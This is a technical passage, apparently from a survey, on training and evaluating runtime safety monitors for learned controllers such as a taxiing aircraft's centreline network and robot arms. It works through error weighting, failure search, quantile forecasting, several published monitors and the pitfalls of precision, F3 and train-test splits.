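The monitor's input is a number o, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The true state is o + e, where e is noise that is not part of the input and is also drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The system fails if o + e is at least c, and the developer knows c.

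When c = 1 and o is positive, the system fails if e is at least 1 − o, which has a probability of o/2. Even the most alarming observation, o = 1, means only a 50% chance of failure. A monitor that minimises total errors should warn only when failure is more likely than not, so it never warns. On a square with o on one side and e on the other, the failures fill a triangle with an area of 0.5 out of 4, or one eighth of all cases. The monitor is therefore right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure.

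For larger values of c, failures are even rarer and the monitor still never warns. More data does not help, because the monitor already uses the exact probabilities, and never warning gives the fewest errors. The 87.5% figure is specific to this example. With less noise, a monitor could warn of much rarer failures, because some observations would make failure more likely than not.

Farid and colleagues fix this by changing what the training minimises. The total error is

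(missed share of failures) × (share of runs that fail) + (false alarm share of safe runs) × (share of runs that are safe)

When failures are rare, the first product is tiny whatever the monitor does. The developer therefore chooses weights 1 − λ and λ to replace the two shares of runs. With λ = 0.5, both kinds of error count equally however rare failures are. In the example, each failure then counts seven times as much as each safe case, and the best monitor warns whenever the chance of failure is above 12.5%, which happens when o is above 0.25.

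| | Lowest total error | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 100% | 6.25% |
| Safe cases with a false alarm | 0% | 29.5% |
| Total error | 12.5% | 26.6% |

The total error more than doubles, but the monitor becomes useful. Whether false alarms in 29.5% of safe cases are acceptable depends on the fallback. If the fallback is to stop a taxiing aircraft, stopping that often would make the system useless, so a developer would choose a larger λ.

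Farid and colleagues also prove upper limits on the error rates of monitors trained in this way, and test the monitors on a drone. Their analysis shows that the guarantee is limited mainly by the number of examples of the rarer class, so once safe runs are plentiful, adding more hardly improves it. Weighting does not remove this limit. With two failures in 1,996 runs, a weight of 997 balances the totals, but the monitor still learns from only two failures and may simply memorise them. Searching provides more failures, and weighting then sets how much they count in training.

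### Counting failures by run and by window

The taxiing data is roughly balanced by run, with about half of the runs including a distance violation. But a monitor trains on time windows, and only three of a run's 189 windows come just before a single brief violation. If half of the runs contain one such violation, the windows that should trigger an early warning make up about 0.8% of the data.

A longer horizon raises the share of unsafe windows, because more windows reach the violation. Sharifi and colleagues limited their comparison of horizons to 12 seconds, partly because beyond that the mix of safe and unsafe windows changed so much that scores for short and long horizons were no longer comparable. Developers can also raise the share by dropping some of the uneventful windows or by giving the rare ones more weight.

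All of these changes distort the monitor's probabilities. Suppose half the windows in the training data precede a violation, but only 1% do in operation. If the monitor forecasts a 90% chance of violation, its odds are 9 to 1. The overall odds of a violation are 99 times lower in operation than in the training data, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. This correction assumes that the failures in training look like the ones in operation, and a search can break that assumption by collecting some kinds of failure more than others.

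### Learning from the monitor's own errors

Once a first version of the monitor exists, the next round of simulation can target conditions where the monitor makes mistakes, rather than conditions where the system fails. If TaxiNet fails constantly in some condition but the monitor predicts every failure correctly, more runs there would add little.

VerifAI supports this kind of analysis with an error table, in which each row is a failed case and each column is a scenario parameter. The toolkit searches the table for recurring values, which a developer can use to understand the errors or steer the sampler. Dreossi and colleagues use the table for errors made by a neural network that detects cars, but it also works for a monitor's missed violations and false alarms.

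A regression tree turns such a table into simple rules. It takes the scenario parameters and the monitor's average error in each run, and looks for the single split that makes the errors within each group as similar as possible. Then it splits each group again. Here is an invented example with 400 taxiing runs:

| Group of runs | Runs | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.4 m |
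| Cloud cover up to 60% | 240 | 0.2 m |
| Cloud cover above 60% | 160 | 0.7 m |
| Cloud cover above 60%, start within 3 m of the line | 120 | 0.5 m |
| Cloud cover above 60%, start more than 3 m from the line | 40 | 1.3 m |

The last group contains a tenth of the runs but has more than three times the average error. The developer can simulate a few hundred more runs with heavy cloud and a distant start, retrain the monitor and fit a new tree.

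The runs for the tree should be ones the monitor did not train on, because its errors on training runs are misleadingly small. After the extra training, the developer also needs fresh runs for the final test. Some errors will remain however many runs the developer adds, because the same scenario can end differently when repeated.

Some evidence suggests that targeted data helps the driving system itself. Ramakrishna and colleagues retrained the car's neural network on the original data plus 50 high-risk scenes found by Random Neighborhood Search. In a test of 80 scenes, the retrained car committed infractions in 6, compared with 11 before. The difference is small and may be partly due to chance. The network is also a controller, and a monitor may respond differently to targeted data.

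### Searches find what their score rewards

The main objection to all of these methods is that a search finds the failures that score highest. If the score is a poor measure of danger, the training data will be full of high-scoring runs that are not the most dangerous.

In the CARLA experiment, the risk score used an estimated collision rate instead of counting collisions directly. That estimate rises when a detector finds the camera images unusual, so a sampler can raise the score by producing strange-looking scenes. Infractions stayed low even in high-risk scenes, which Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute to a well-trained controller and a working emergency brake. Guided Bayesian Optimization had the most high-risk scenes, but Random Neighborhood Search had the most scenes with infractions. A monitor trained on the 92% would learn mostly from scenes without infractions.

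Using the safety metric itself as the search score partly solves this problem. For the taxiing aircraft, the score is then the metric's largest value during the run, rather than an estimate of risk. A bad score wastes simulation time and skews the mix of runs, but it does not cause a safe run to be labeled a violation, because the labels come from the metric regardless of how the search found the run.

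Even a perfect score can lead a search to repeat the most extreme failure. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, avoid this by sampling failures instead of looking for the worst one. Their method draws conditions with a probability proportional to

(how likely the condition is) × e^(cost)

where the cost measures how badly the system does. Suppose failure A has a cost of 3 and occurs in 1% of cases, and failure B has a cost of 2 and occurs in 10%. An optimiser would return only A. Dawson and Fan's formula gives A a weight of 0.20 and B a weight of 0.74, so B appears almost four times as often and both end up in the data.

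They tried this on problems such as drone swarms, power grids and a jet's ground collision avoidance, and report that it found a more diverse and representative set of failures than optimisation did. Their fastest version needs a simulator that can compute how the cost changes with each condition, which ordinary driving and flight simulators generally cannot do. A slower version works without this ability. The developer also has to know how likely the conditions are. The scale of the cost matters too, since doubling both costs would make A and B appear almost equally often.

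A search won't find a failure if it never varies the condition that causes the failure, whatever score it uses. Passive runs with a wide range of conditions offer a partial check, because violations far from any that the search found show that it missed something. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 passive runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

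## Training a monitor on the histories

Developers can train several kinds of monitor on labelled histories. Sharifi and colleagues trained neural networks to forecast the safety metric and raised a warning when the forecast reached the limit. Other groups predict failure directly, use the runs to set limits for written rules, or fit a probability model of the whole system. Some roboticists train only on successful runs.

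### Forecasting a range of outcomes

For the taxiing aircraft, each training example contains 31 numbers, which cover nine seconds of recorded history and the four scenario parameters. A network uses these to forecast the safety metric for each of the next three seconds. Sharifi and colleagues trained separate networks for the distance and heading requirements. They chose a three-second forecast because they took that as the minimum time a person needs to take control of a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour. The driving data set was too small for long histories, so the networks trained on it used only three seconds of history.

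The networks forecast several quantiles of the metric for each second, because a single forecast doesn't show how large its error might be. A forecast of −0.5, half a metre inside the limit, is reassuring if such forecasts are usually right to within 10 cm, but not if they are often wrong by a metre. The true metric should exceed the 0.5 quantile, or median, half the time and the 0.995 quantile only 0.5% of the time.

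To make a network forecast a chosen quantile q, developers penalise errors in the two directions differently. If y is the true value and ŷ the forecast, the quantile loss is

q × (y − ŷ) when the forecast is too low

(1 − q) × (ŷ − y) when the forecast is too high

Suppose the true metric turns out to be −0.2 m:

| Forecast | Error | Loss for q = 0.5 | Loss for q = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 m | 0.5 m too low | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
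| 0.3 m | 0.5 m too high | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

A forecast that is too low makes the aircraft look safer than it is. For the 0.995 quantile, the training loss penalizes this error 199 times as heavily as an equal error on the cautious side, which pushes the forecast upwards. Raising the forecast by 1 cm reduces the loss by 0.995 cm when the true value lies above it and increases the loss by 0.005 cm when the true value lies below it. The average loss stops falling when the true value lies above the forecast in only 0.5% of cases, so the forecast settles at the 0.995 quantile.

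The monitor warns if the chosen quantile of the forecast is zero or more in any of the three seconds. Suppose the forecast for one second is a normal distribution with a mean of −1 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A monitor that uses the median, −1 m, does not warn. A monitor that uses the 0.995 quantile, −1 + 2.58 × 0.5 ≈ 0.29 m, does warn, although the aircraft will most likely be 4 m from the line. With the 0.995 quantile, the monitor warns whenever the forecast probability of a violation is at least 0.5% in any one second.

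Learning to forecast extreme quantiles takes a lot of data. The driving set contains about 3,000 seconds, so only about 15 of its values would lie above a perfect forecast of the 0.995 quantile, which gives a network very little to learn from.

### Four forecasting networks

Sharifi and colleagues took four existing designs from GluonTS, a software library for forecasting.

| Network | How it reads the history | How it forecasts |
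|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) | With attention, which gives different moments different weights | All seconds at once |
| MQCNN | With filters that slide along the series | All seconds at once |
| Seq2Seq | With similar filters, in a plainer design | All seconds at once |
| DeepAR | One record at a time, updating an internal memory | One second at a time |

DeepAR forecasts one second at a time and uses each forecast as input for the next, so its errors can build up over a long horizon. It takes only the past safety metric and the scenario parameters as input, and cannot take the learned component's outputs over time. The team included it as a baseline because it does well in forecasting competitions. DeepAR differs from the other networks in several ways, so one cannot tell from the comparison how much TinyTaxiNet's outputs add to a forecast.

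The team divided the data by time, using the first 70% for training, the next 10% to choose settings such as the learning rate, and the last 20% for testing. Because training involves random choices, they trained each network 30 times with its best settings and averaged the results. The whole study took more than 7,500 GPU hours.

### What the forecasts caught and missed

TFT gave the best results overall. In the table below, precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted. The counts are numbers of time windows, averaged over the 30 repetitions.

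| Requirement | Quantile | Precision | Recall | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft distance | 0.5 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 729 | 348 |
| Aircraft distance | 0.995 | 92.4% | 100.0% | 17 | 4,026 |
| Aircraft heading | 0.5 | 80.4% | 61.8% | 867 | 345 |
| Aircraft heading | 0.995 | 30.8% | 93.2% | 154 | 4,809 |
| Car distance | 0.5 | 88.0% | 62.7% | 56 | 13 |
| Car distance | 0.995 | 60.5% | 98.5% | 2 | 97 |

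These figures imply about 49,000 windows with a violation for the aircraft's distance, 2,270 for its heading and 149 for the car. Distance, where the result looks almost perfect, is the easiest case because the aircraft often stays outside the limit for a long time after crossing it. Heading violations are rarer and briefer, and more than two-thirds of the heading warnings at the 0.995 quantile were false.

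Moving from the median to the 0.995 quantile prevented about 710 misses for each of the two aircraft requirements. It added about five false alarms per prevented miss for distance, six for heading, and fewer than two for the car. Most forecasting methods produce a single value that corresponds to the median, and a monitor built on one would have missed more than a third of the heading and driving violations.

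All four networks become more cautious at the 0.995 quantile, but to very different degrees. Each cell gives missed violations, then false alarms:

| Network | Aircraft distance | Aircraft heading | Car distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 17 / 4,026 | 154 / 4,809 | 2 / 97 |
| DeepAR | 10 / 19,859 | 578 / 13,203 | 13 / 87 |
| MQCNN | 1,038 / 2,225 | 595 / 6,069 | 2 / 181 |
| Seq2Seq | 1,670 / 1,643 | 989 / 3,983 | 7 / 158 |

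DeepAR missed even fewer distance violations than TFT but raised five times as many false alarms. For the car, the two networks performed more similarly, probably because transformers such as TFT need more training data than the driving dataset provides.

Sharifi and colleagues summarise precision P and recall R with the F₃ score, 10PR / (9P + R), which gives recall much more weight. Monitors with similar F₃ scores can miss very different numbers of violations. For the aircraft's distance, TFT scored 0.992 and MQCNN 0.976, but MQCNN missed about 60 times as many. The average quantile loss is also a poor guide for choosing a monitor. DeepAR's loss at the 0.995 quantile was less than a fifth of MQCNN's, but it raised nine times as many false distance alarms. Developers therefore need to compare the counts of missed violations and false alarms.

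Sharifi and colleagues also fitted a regression tree to find the conditions in which TFT's distance warnings were least accurate. The F₃ score was lowest, at 0.952, on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud. It was 0.973 on clearer afternoons and 0.984 on mornings when the aircraft started with a heading between −10° and −7.5°. The tree explained 68% of the variation between scenarios. They left retraining on extra runs from these conditions for later work.

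### A longer horizon and the cost of running the monitor

An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 15 m in 3 seconds and 60 m in 12 seconds, so a longer horizon would leave much more room to react. Sharifi and colleagues tested horizons of 3 and 12 seconds on the taxiing data, each with histories one, three and nine times as long as the horizon.

Accuracy generally fell when the forecast horizon increased from 3 to 12 seconds. For the aircraft's distance, every network missed a larger share of violations at 12 seconds, and the increase was greater for TFT than for DeepAR. DeepAR was the most accurate network at 12 seconds, but its best F₃ score there was below TFT's best at 3 seconds. Three seconds of history was too short for any network to forecast the heading well, but otherwise a longer history helped only a little.

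TFT, MQCNN and Seq2Seq took about 2 milliseconds per forecast, whatever the horizon. DeepAR took about 10 milliseconds at the 12-second horizon with 36 seconds of history, and far longer with 108 seconds. For comparison, the rules of a university race for driverless cars allow the planning and control software 10 milliseconds per cycle. TFT used the most memory, about 175 MB for the model and up to 700 MB while forecasting, which is 17.5% of the memory of a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots. The team measured these times on a data-centre processor, and an aircraft's onboard computer would probably be slower. Even a tenfold slowdown would matter little in the taxiing example, where the monitor receives one record per second.

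### Reading danger from an agent's own estimates

A forecasting monitor needs measurements of a safety metric during operation. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement for systems controlled by a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Many such agents compute a Q-value for each possible action, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. If an agent was penalized for collisions during training, its Q-values should fall as a collision becomes likely.

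The method first groups similar situations by dividing every Q-value by a fixed bucket size and rounding up. Situations with the same results belong to the same group. With a bucket size of 0.2, a situation with Q-values 0.35 and 0.81 and another with 0.39 and 0.95 both become 2 and 5, so they are in the same group. In a highway driving simulation, this reduced 115,730 recorded situations to 136 groups.

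Zolfagharian and colleagues then turn each run into a list of yes-or-no entries, one per group, recording whether the agent was ever in that group. They train a random forest on these lists, with a single label per run. A random forest averages the predictions of decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. In operation, the monitor updates the list at every step and computes a new probability of failure.

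The trees' predictions vary, so the monitor also computes a confidence interval, the average prediction ± 1.96σ/√m, where m is the number of trees and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. It warns when the upper end of the interval exceeds 50%. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested this on two standard control problems and the highway simulation, with 1,000 test runs each. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a run fails if the cart leaves its track. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley without crossing the left edge.

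| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Failures among them | 215 | 279 | 222 |
| Test failures predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| Safe test runs with a false alarm | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average steps between warning and failure | 104 | 74 | 3 |

A few hundred failures were enough for the two simple problems. On the highway task, which is closest to a real application, the monitor missed about a third of the collisions and gave only three steps' notice on average. This may be partly because the list omits how often and in what order the agent visited each group. Recording the number of visits instead improved predictions late in a run but raised false alarms from 46 to 67.

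The forest also learns from complete runs but receives unfinished ones in operation, so it has little information at the start of a run. Using the upper end of the interval partly compensates for this. In Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, the monitor reached its best accuracy in 24% fewer steps than with the average prediction alone.

This method works only if the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions and its supplier exposes the Q-values. TinyTaxiNet has no Q-values because it estimates a position and does not choose between actions.

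### Using simulation to set the limits of written rules

A trained forecaster is hard for a certifier to inspect. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu do the learning on the ground and put only readable checks on board. They worked on another centreline-tracking network in X-Plane.

Their analysis software, SYSAI, runs the simulator and fits a statistical model that predicts the aircraft's largest distance from the line in a run. It chooses each new run to improve the model, mostly from starting conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe. When the limit on distance from the line was 30 feet, almost every run failed. At 40 feet, about 12 m, roughly half succeeded, and runs that started left of the line did much better than those that started right of it. Under the 40-foot limit, the system performed satisfactorily only between about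 9 am and 1 pm. Pictures taken earlier in the day were darker than the network's training images, and at 3 pm the aircraft's shadow fell across the view, much as it did in the Berkeley team's tests.

Engineers turn these findings into temporal logic rules, which a second program, R2U2, checks up to ten times per second during taxiing. One rule raises an alarm if a heading error above 10° lasts more than 10 seconds. Another could allow at most three out-of-range estimates in 20 seconds, so a single bad image does not stop the aircraft.

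To develop a rule for dirt on the camera lens, He and colleagues placed a black square on different parts of the simulated image and recorded how the aircraft behaved. The square was harmless in many places but dangerous near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel that the network probably uses to find the centreline. In operation, a conventional program locates any dirt on the lens, and the monitor compares its position with a risk map made from these results. A simpler rule that reacts to every spot above a certain size would cause many false alarms.

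Engineers can read and discuss each of these rules, and R2U2 needs no neural network of its own. But engineers can only simulate a cause of failure, such as dirt on the lens, if someone has thought of it, whereas a forecaster could react to an unforeseen cause if it moves the aircraft in a familiar way. He and colleagues present their design as a draft process and don't report how many failures the monitor catches, so nobody can yet compare its accuracy with that of the forecasting networks.

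### Probability models with guarantees

Other researchers want to prove properties of the warnings. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) do most of the computation before the system starts operating. They test their method on two simulated water tanks that drain steadily while a controller refills one at a time. Neither tank may run empty or overflow within the next ten time steps.

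The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible water levels into small intervals. From each interval, allow a move to every interval that the water could reach from at least one level inside it.
2. Run the real system in simulation and record how often its level estimates are wrong, and by how much.
3. Combine both into a probabilistic automaton, a model with a finite number of states in which some moves have known probabilities and others remain open. For every state, compute the probability of staying safe, assuming the worst choice wherever a move is open.
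4. Store the results in a table that the monitor consults in operation.

The monitor rarely knows the exact state, so it weights each possible state's chance of staying safe by the probability of that state. If the water has a 0.7 probability of being at a level with a 99% chance of staying safe, and a 0.3 probability of being at a level with a 60% chance, the monitor outputs 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 87%.

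Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the real chance of staying safe is at least as high as the reported one, under two main assumptions. The automaton must never be safer than the real system, and the estimated probabilities of the states must match how often those states occur. They cannot prove the first assumption, because the error rates from step 2 describe average behaviour in simulation. In 500 test runs, 74 of which failed, the reported probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 0.25 percentage points on average.

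Average error rates would be a bigger problem for the taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet's errors depend on the time of day and the clouds, so a single set of error rates would be too low for the conditions in which it errs most. Adding time of day and cloud cover to the automaton would enlarge the table. The table for two tanks already had 51,005 entries and took 24 hours to compute on a server with 80 processors, and a third tank with the same 101 levels would make it more than 100 times larger.

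In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use simulated runs to learn the probabilities of the moves in a hidden Markov model. In this kind of model, the monitor receives only noisy observations of the system's state. They estimate an interval for each probability rather than a single value, and the interval narrows as more data arrive.

Suppose the interval for a move's probability starts at 1% to 99%, with a weight of ten observations. If the simulated system visits a state 90 times and makes the move nine times, the interval's lower end becomes (10 × 0.01 + 9) / 100 = 9.1% and its upper end becomes (10 × 0.99 + 9) / 100 = 18.9%. If the system visits another state only twice and never makes the move, the interval is still about 1% to 83%, whereas an ordinary model would give the move a probability of zero. To compute the risk, the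 monitor chooses the values within the intervals that make a violation most likely, so a lack of data leads to a cautious estimate. The training procedure then simulates more runs around histories whose risk remains uncertain.

In a test with two robots that must not collide, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the histories, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. Skurka and colleagues prove that with unlimited runs the intervals converge to the true probabilities, provided the model has the same states as the real system. To meet this requirement for a camera-based system, developers would have to know every condition that affects the network's errors and include it in the model. The guarantee did not apply to versions of the tests that hid some variables from the learner.

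The interval models also missed fewer dangers than two monitors that learned directly from the data, a simple regression and a neural network designed for systems without randomness. These were weak baselines, and Skurka and colleagues did not test a forecaster like TFT. On a large airport landing problem, with 10,760 states, every method's risk estimates were far from the correct values, and on a version with 21,520 states, training did not finish within 12 hours. Computing one risk estimate took about 20 milliseconds on a problem with 2,161 states, ten times as long as TFT needs for a forecast.

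### The case for training without failures

All the monitors described so far learn from runs that include failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) argues against this for robot arms. Causing failures on purpose can damage the robot and its surroundings. Robots can also fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all, and a monitor trained on some kinds of failure may miss the others.

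Their monitor, FIPER, is trained only on successful runs and checks for two signs of trouble. One is unfamiliar camera images. FIPER feeds a compressed form of each image to two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second was trained to match the first network's outputs on images from successful runs. The match is poor on unfamiliar images, so FIPER uses the difference between the two outputs as the score.

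The other sign is indecision. These robots generate their movements partly at random, so FIPER samples a batch of possible next movements and measures how scattered they are, using entropy rather than the average spread. If half of the movements pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the spread is large even though the robot is in no difficulty, but entropy stays fairly low because the movements form two tight clusters. FIPER adds up each score over a short period and warns only if both exceed their thresholds.

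It sets the thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses a small set of recorded runs to limit the rate of future errors. Fifty successful runs were enough for each of three simulated tasks, and ten for each of two tasks on real robots. The best argument for the approach is that a developer can record ten successful runs on the real machine in an afternoon, without a simulator.

With the thresholds that gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. With a stricter kind of threshold, it caught 72% of failures but raised false alarms in only 16% of successful runs. Accuracy, averaged over failed and successful runs, ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. Römer and colleagues deliberately changed the objects and scenes in many test runs, which makes false alarms more likely than in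 routine operation.

The stricter thresholds come with a provable limit on the share of false alarms in successful runs that resemble the recorded ones. There is no such limit for missed failures, because proving one would require examples of failures. A developer of a taxiing aircraft would probably care more about a guarantee on missed failures than one on false alarms.

Simulation makes it safe to collect failures, but a simulator produces only the failures its scenarios allow. This limits a forecaster of the safety metric less than a detector of particular faults, because very different errors all end with the aircraft moving away from the line. Monitors trained only on successes have much the same weakness as other detectors of unusual inputs, which can miss failures in ordinary-looking conditions. For example, an aircraft that steadily follows its imaginary line may produce normal images.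 TinyTaxiNet gives one fixed estimate per image, so FIPER's test for indecision would not work on it.

### Robot monitors trained on labelled failures

Römer and colleagues compared FIPER only with other methods that train without failures, so their experiments do not show what training on failures would have added. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs from two simulated robot-arm benchmarks and a real arm. Each run has a single label, as in SAFECAST.

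A single label leaves open when the failure began, and Park and colleagues do not mark that moment separately. Their network gives every step a failure score, and two rules shape the scores during training:

- The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
- Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise should exceed the average before it by a set margin.

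Suppose a failed run has the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, the highest score in a successful run is 0.4, and both rules use a margin of 0.5. The highest scores of the two runs differ by 0.2, so the first rule gives a penalty of 0.3. Training then raises the 0.6 and lowers the 0.4. The second rule splits the failed run at its sharpest rise, which is at the third step. The scores average 0.15 before that step and 0.55 from it onward, a difference of 0.4, so the second rule gives a penalty of 0.1. The calm early steps of the failed run keep their low scores, even though the whole run is labeled a failure.

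Park and colleagues first report how existing methods did on a simulated benchmark with OpenVLA, a robot model that completed 51% of its tasks. Methods that detect departures from normal runs had a balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%, of 53% to 76% on tasks from the training set and 49% to 64% on new tasks. FIPER's indecision score, used alone, had a balanced accuracy of 61% on the training tasks.

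Park and colleagues' network outperformed every method they compared it with, on both familiar and new tasks, across the benchmarks and the real arm. It beat the best of the other methods that learned from labelled failures by up to 11.7% in balanced accuracy, so how a monitor uses the labels matters as well as having them. It also ran over 2,000 times faster than a monitor that uses a large vision-language model to judge the robot's progress.

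The network's warning threshold still comes from conformal prediction on successful runs, as in FIPER, so developers can train on simulated failures and calibrate on successful runs. Its alarms came close to when the failure began. That may be early enough for a robot arm that can stop at once, but a rolling aircraft needs the warning before it reaches the limit.

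## What test scores on simulated data show

In the taxiing study, TFT at its most cautious setting warned of almost every distance violation, and 92.4% of its warnings were correct. Its F₃ score was 0.992 out of a possible 1. But Sharifi and colleagues tested it on windows that were, in several ways, easier than those a monitor would receive at an airport.

### How common violations were

The study's results table doesn't list the base rate, which is the share of time windows that contain a violation, but the published counts imply about 49,000 violation windows, the figure given earlier. TFT's 4,026 false alarms made up 7.6% of its roughly 53,000 warnings, and it missed only 17 violations.

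The test data were the last fifth of 1,996 runs of about 200 seconds each, which gives an estimated 80,000 windows at one per second. Of these, 61% contained a violation. The other 31,000 or so were safe, so 4,026 false alarms correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

The true base rate was probably lower. Only 52% of the runs had a distance violation in their last fifth, so if all runs were equally long, at most 52% of the windows could contain one. A base rate of 52% would mean about 94,000 windows and a false-alarm rate of about 9%. The team published its data set, so a developer who needs exact figures can count the windows.

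If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are correct is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

TFT's recall was almost exactly 1. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same in operation, the share of correct warnings would fall with the base rate like this:

| Windows with a violation | Correct warnings, 13% false-alarm rate | Correct warnings, 9% false-alarm rate |
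|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.11% |

In the last row, only one warning in about 1,300 is correct, or one in 900 at the lower false-alarm rate. Danger in one window in 10,000 is still frequent, with a violation about every three hours of taxiing. A system fit for an airport would break its limit less often, so an even smaller share of the monitor's warnings would be correct.

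The heading results from the same study show the effect in real test data. Only about 2,270 windows, or 3%, contained a heading violation. TFT caught 93% of them, and its false-alarm rate for heading was 5% to 6%, lower than for distance. But only 31% of its heading warnings were correct, compared with 92% for distance, mostly because heading violations were rarer.

Ferreira and colleagues list recall at a 5% false-alarm rate as a common score for monitors. For a monitor that makes one forecast per second, that rate allows a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

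Developers could address this criticism by resetting the warning threshold. With the median forecast in place of the 0.995 quantile, TFT's false-alarm rate for distance drops to about 1%. At one violation per 10,000 windows, between one warning in 80 and one in 115 would then be correct. But TFT missed 729 violations with the median, compared with 17 with the 0.995 quantile.

For half of the warnings to be correct at that base rate, the monitor could raise only one false alarm per 10,000 safe windows. The test data had 31,000 to 45,000 safe windows, so a monitor that good would have raised about three to five false alarms. Developers would need far more safe runs to confirm such a low rate. They could also recalibrate the threshold on real runs.

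The false-alarm rate itself would also probably fall in normal taxiing, because the simulated aircraft often rolled far from the centreline, where even a good forecaster has trouble predicting whether the aircraft will cross the limit. An aircraft half a metre from the centreline should rarely trigger a warning. Developers can check this by computing the false-alarm rate at different distances from the centreline and weighting the results by how often each distance occurs in operation.

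The number of false alarms is also a poor guide to the number of interruptions, because neighbouring windows are so alike. The 4,026 false alarms could all come from about 100 runs in which the monitor warned for the whole 40 seconds of the test part, or they could be spread over all 1,996 runs, with about two in each. If the fallback stops the aircraft at the first warning, the first case means about 100 unnecessary stops, and the second means one in nearly every run. Precision is the same in both cases, so developers should also count the runs with at least one false alarm.

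### What the F₃ score rewards

The F₃ score, 10PR / (9P + R) for precision P and recall R, is easier to interpret in terms of counts. If C is the number of correct warnings, M the number of missed violations and A the number of false alarms, the formula becomes

F₃ = 10C / (10C + 9M + A)

One missed violation therefore weighs as much as nine false alarms. Sharifi and colleagues chose this weighting because a missed violation can cause an accident, while a false alarm mainly delays flights.

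A monitor that always warns has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the base rate b. Its F₃ score is 10b / (9b + 1), which is 0.94 at a base rate of 61% and 0.92 at 52%. On the distance test, a perfect monitor could therefore score only 0.06 to 0.08 points higher than one that always warns.

The score can stay high even when a monitor raises many false alarms. At the 0.995 quantile, DeepAR raised a false alarm in roughly half of all safe windows and still scored 0.961. TFT's 0.992 is much better, but the difference looks small on a scale from 0 to 1.

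For heading, TFT had an F₃ score of 0.774, while a monitor that always warned would have scored only about 0.2. Part of the gap between 0.774 and the distance monitor's 0.992 reflects how common the violations were, so the gap overstates how much weaker the heading monitor was. If the base rate of distance violations fell to one in 10,000 and the distance monitor kept its recall and false-alarm rate, its F₃ score would drop to about 0.01.

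Runway-detection experiments by Dario and colleagues produced something close to the always-warning monitor. They added noise to images of runways and tested a monitor that checks four simple image properties, such as brightness. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images and the monitor rejected every image, which gives an F₃ score of 0.978. Rejecting everything may be the right response to such bad images, but the score doesn't show that the monitor can tell good detections from bad ones.

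Readers can still use the F₃ score to rank monitors on the same data if they know what an always-warning monitor would have scored. Recall and the false-alarm rate transfer more easily to operation because neither depends directly on the base rate.

### A test on runs already used in training

Sharifi and colleagues split every run by time and tested on the last fifth, so all 1,996 scenarios appear in both the training and test data. The test measures how well a network forecasts the end of a run after training on roughly the first 160 seconds of the same run. In operation, however, the monitor has to handle a new run from its first seconds.

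This split probably makes the task easier. Each scenario has its own combination of the four scenario parameters, and the monitor receives all four as input. A network could learn during training that one combination leads to an aircraft rolling 6 m from the line, and use that in the test. The published results do not show whether any network did so.

The split also leaves the start of each run out of the test. An aircraft that starts away from the line or at an angle to it has to steer back, and by the last 40 seconds it has usually settled into a steady path. Those early movements are probably harder to forecast than the end of the run.

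A monitor needs to work on runs that had not started when its training ended, so a developer should hold out whole runs. Forecasters commonly use a time split instead. The usual reason is that it prevents look-ahead bias, which arises when a model trains on data from after the moment it has to forecast. A time split suits a shop that wants to predict next month's sales of products it already sells.

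Holding out whole runs would require retraining the networks but no extra simulation. A fifth of the runs is about 400, which at full length contain about 80,000 windows, as many as the time split gives.

Even this test would be fairly easy. A Latin hypercube spreads runs evenly along each parameter, so most held-out runs would have conditions similar to those in some training runs. To test the monitor in unfamiliar conditions, developers can hold out a whole region of the parameter space, such as every afternoon run with heavy cloud.

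Dario and colleagues faced the same problem with images. Pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set. So they put all the images of a runway in the same set, with 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for testing.

For the lane-keeping car, a developer would have to hold out whole laps rather than individual episodes, because each lap yields about six episodes that share the same weather. With 31 laps, the test set would be small. No split could test the monitor on a new road, since every lap uses the same track.

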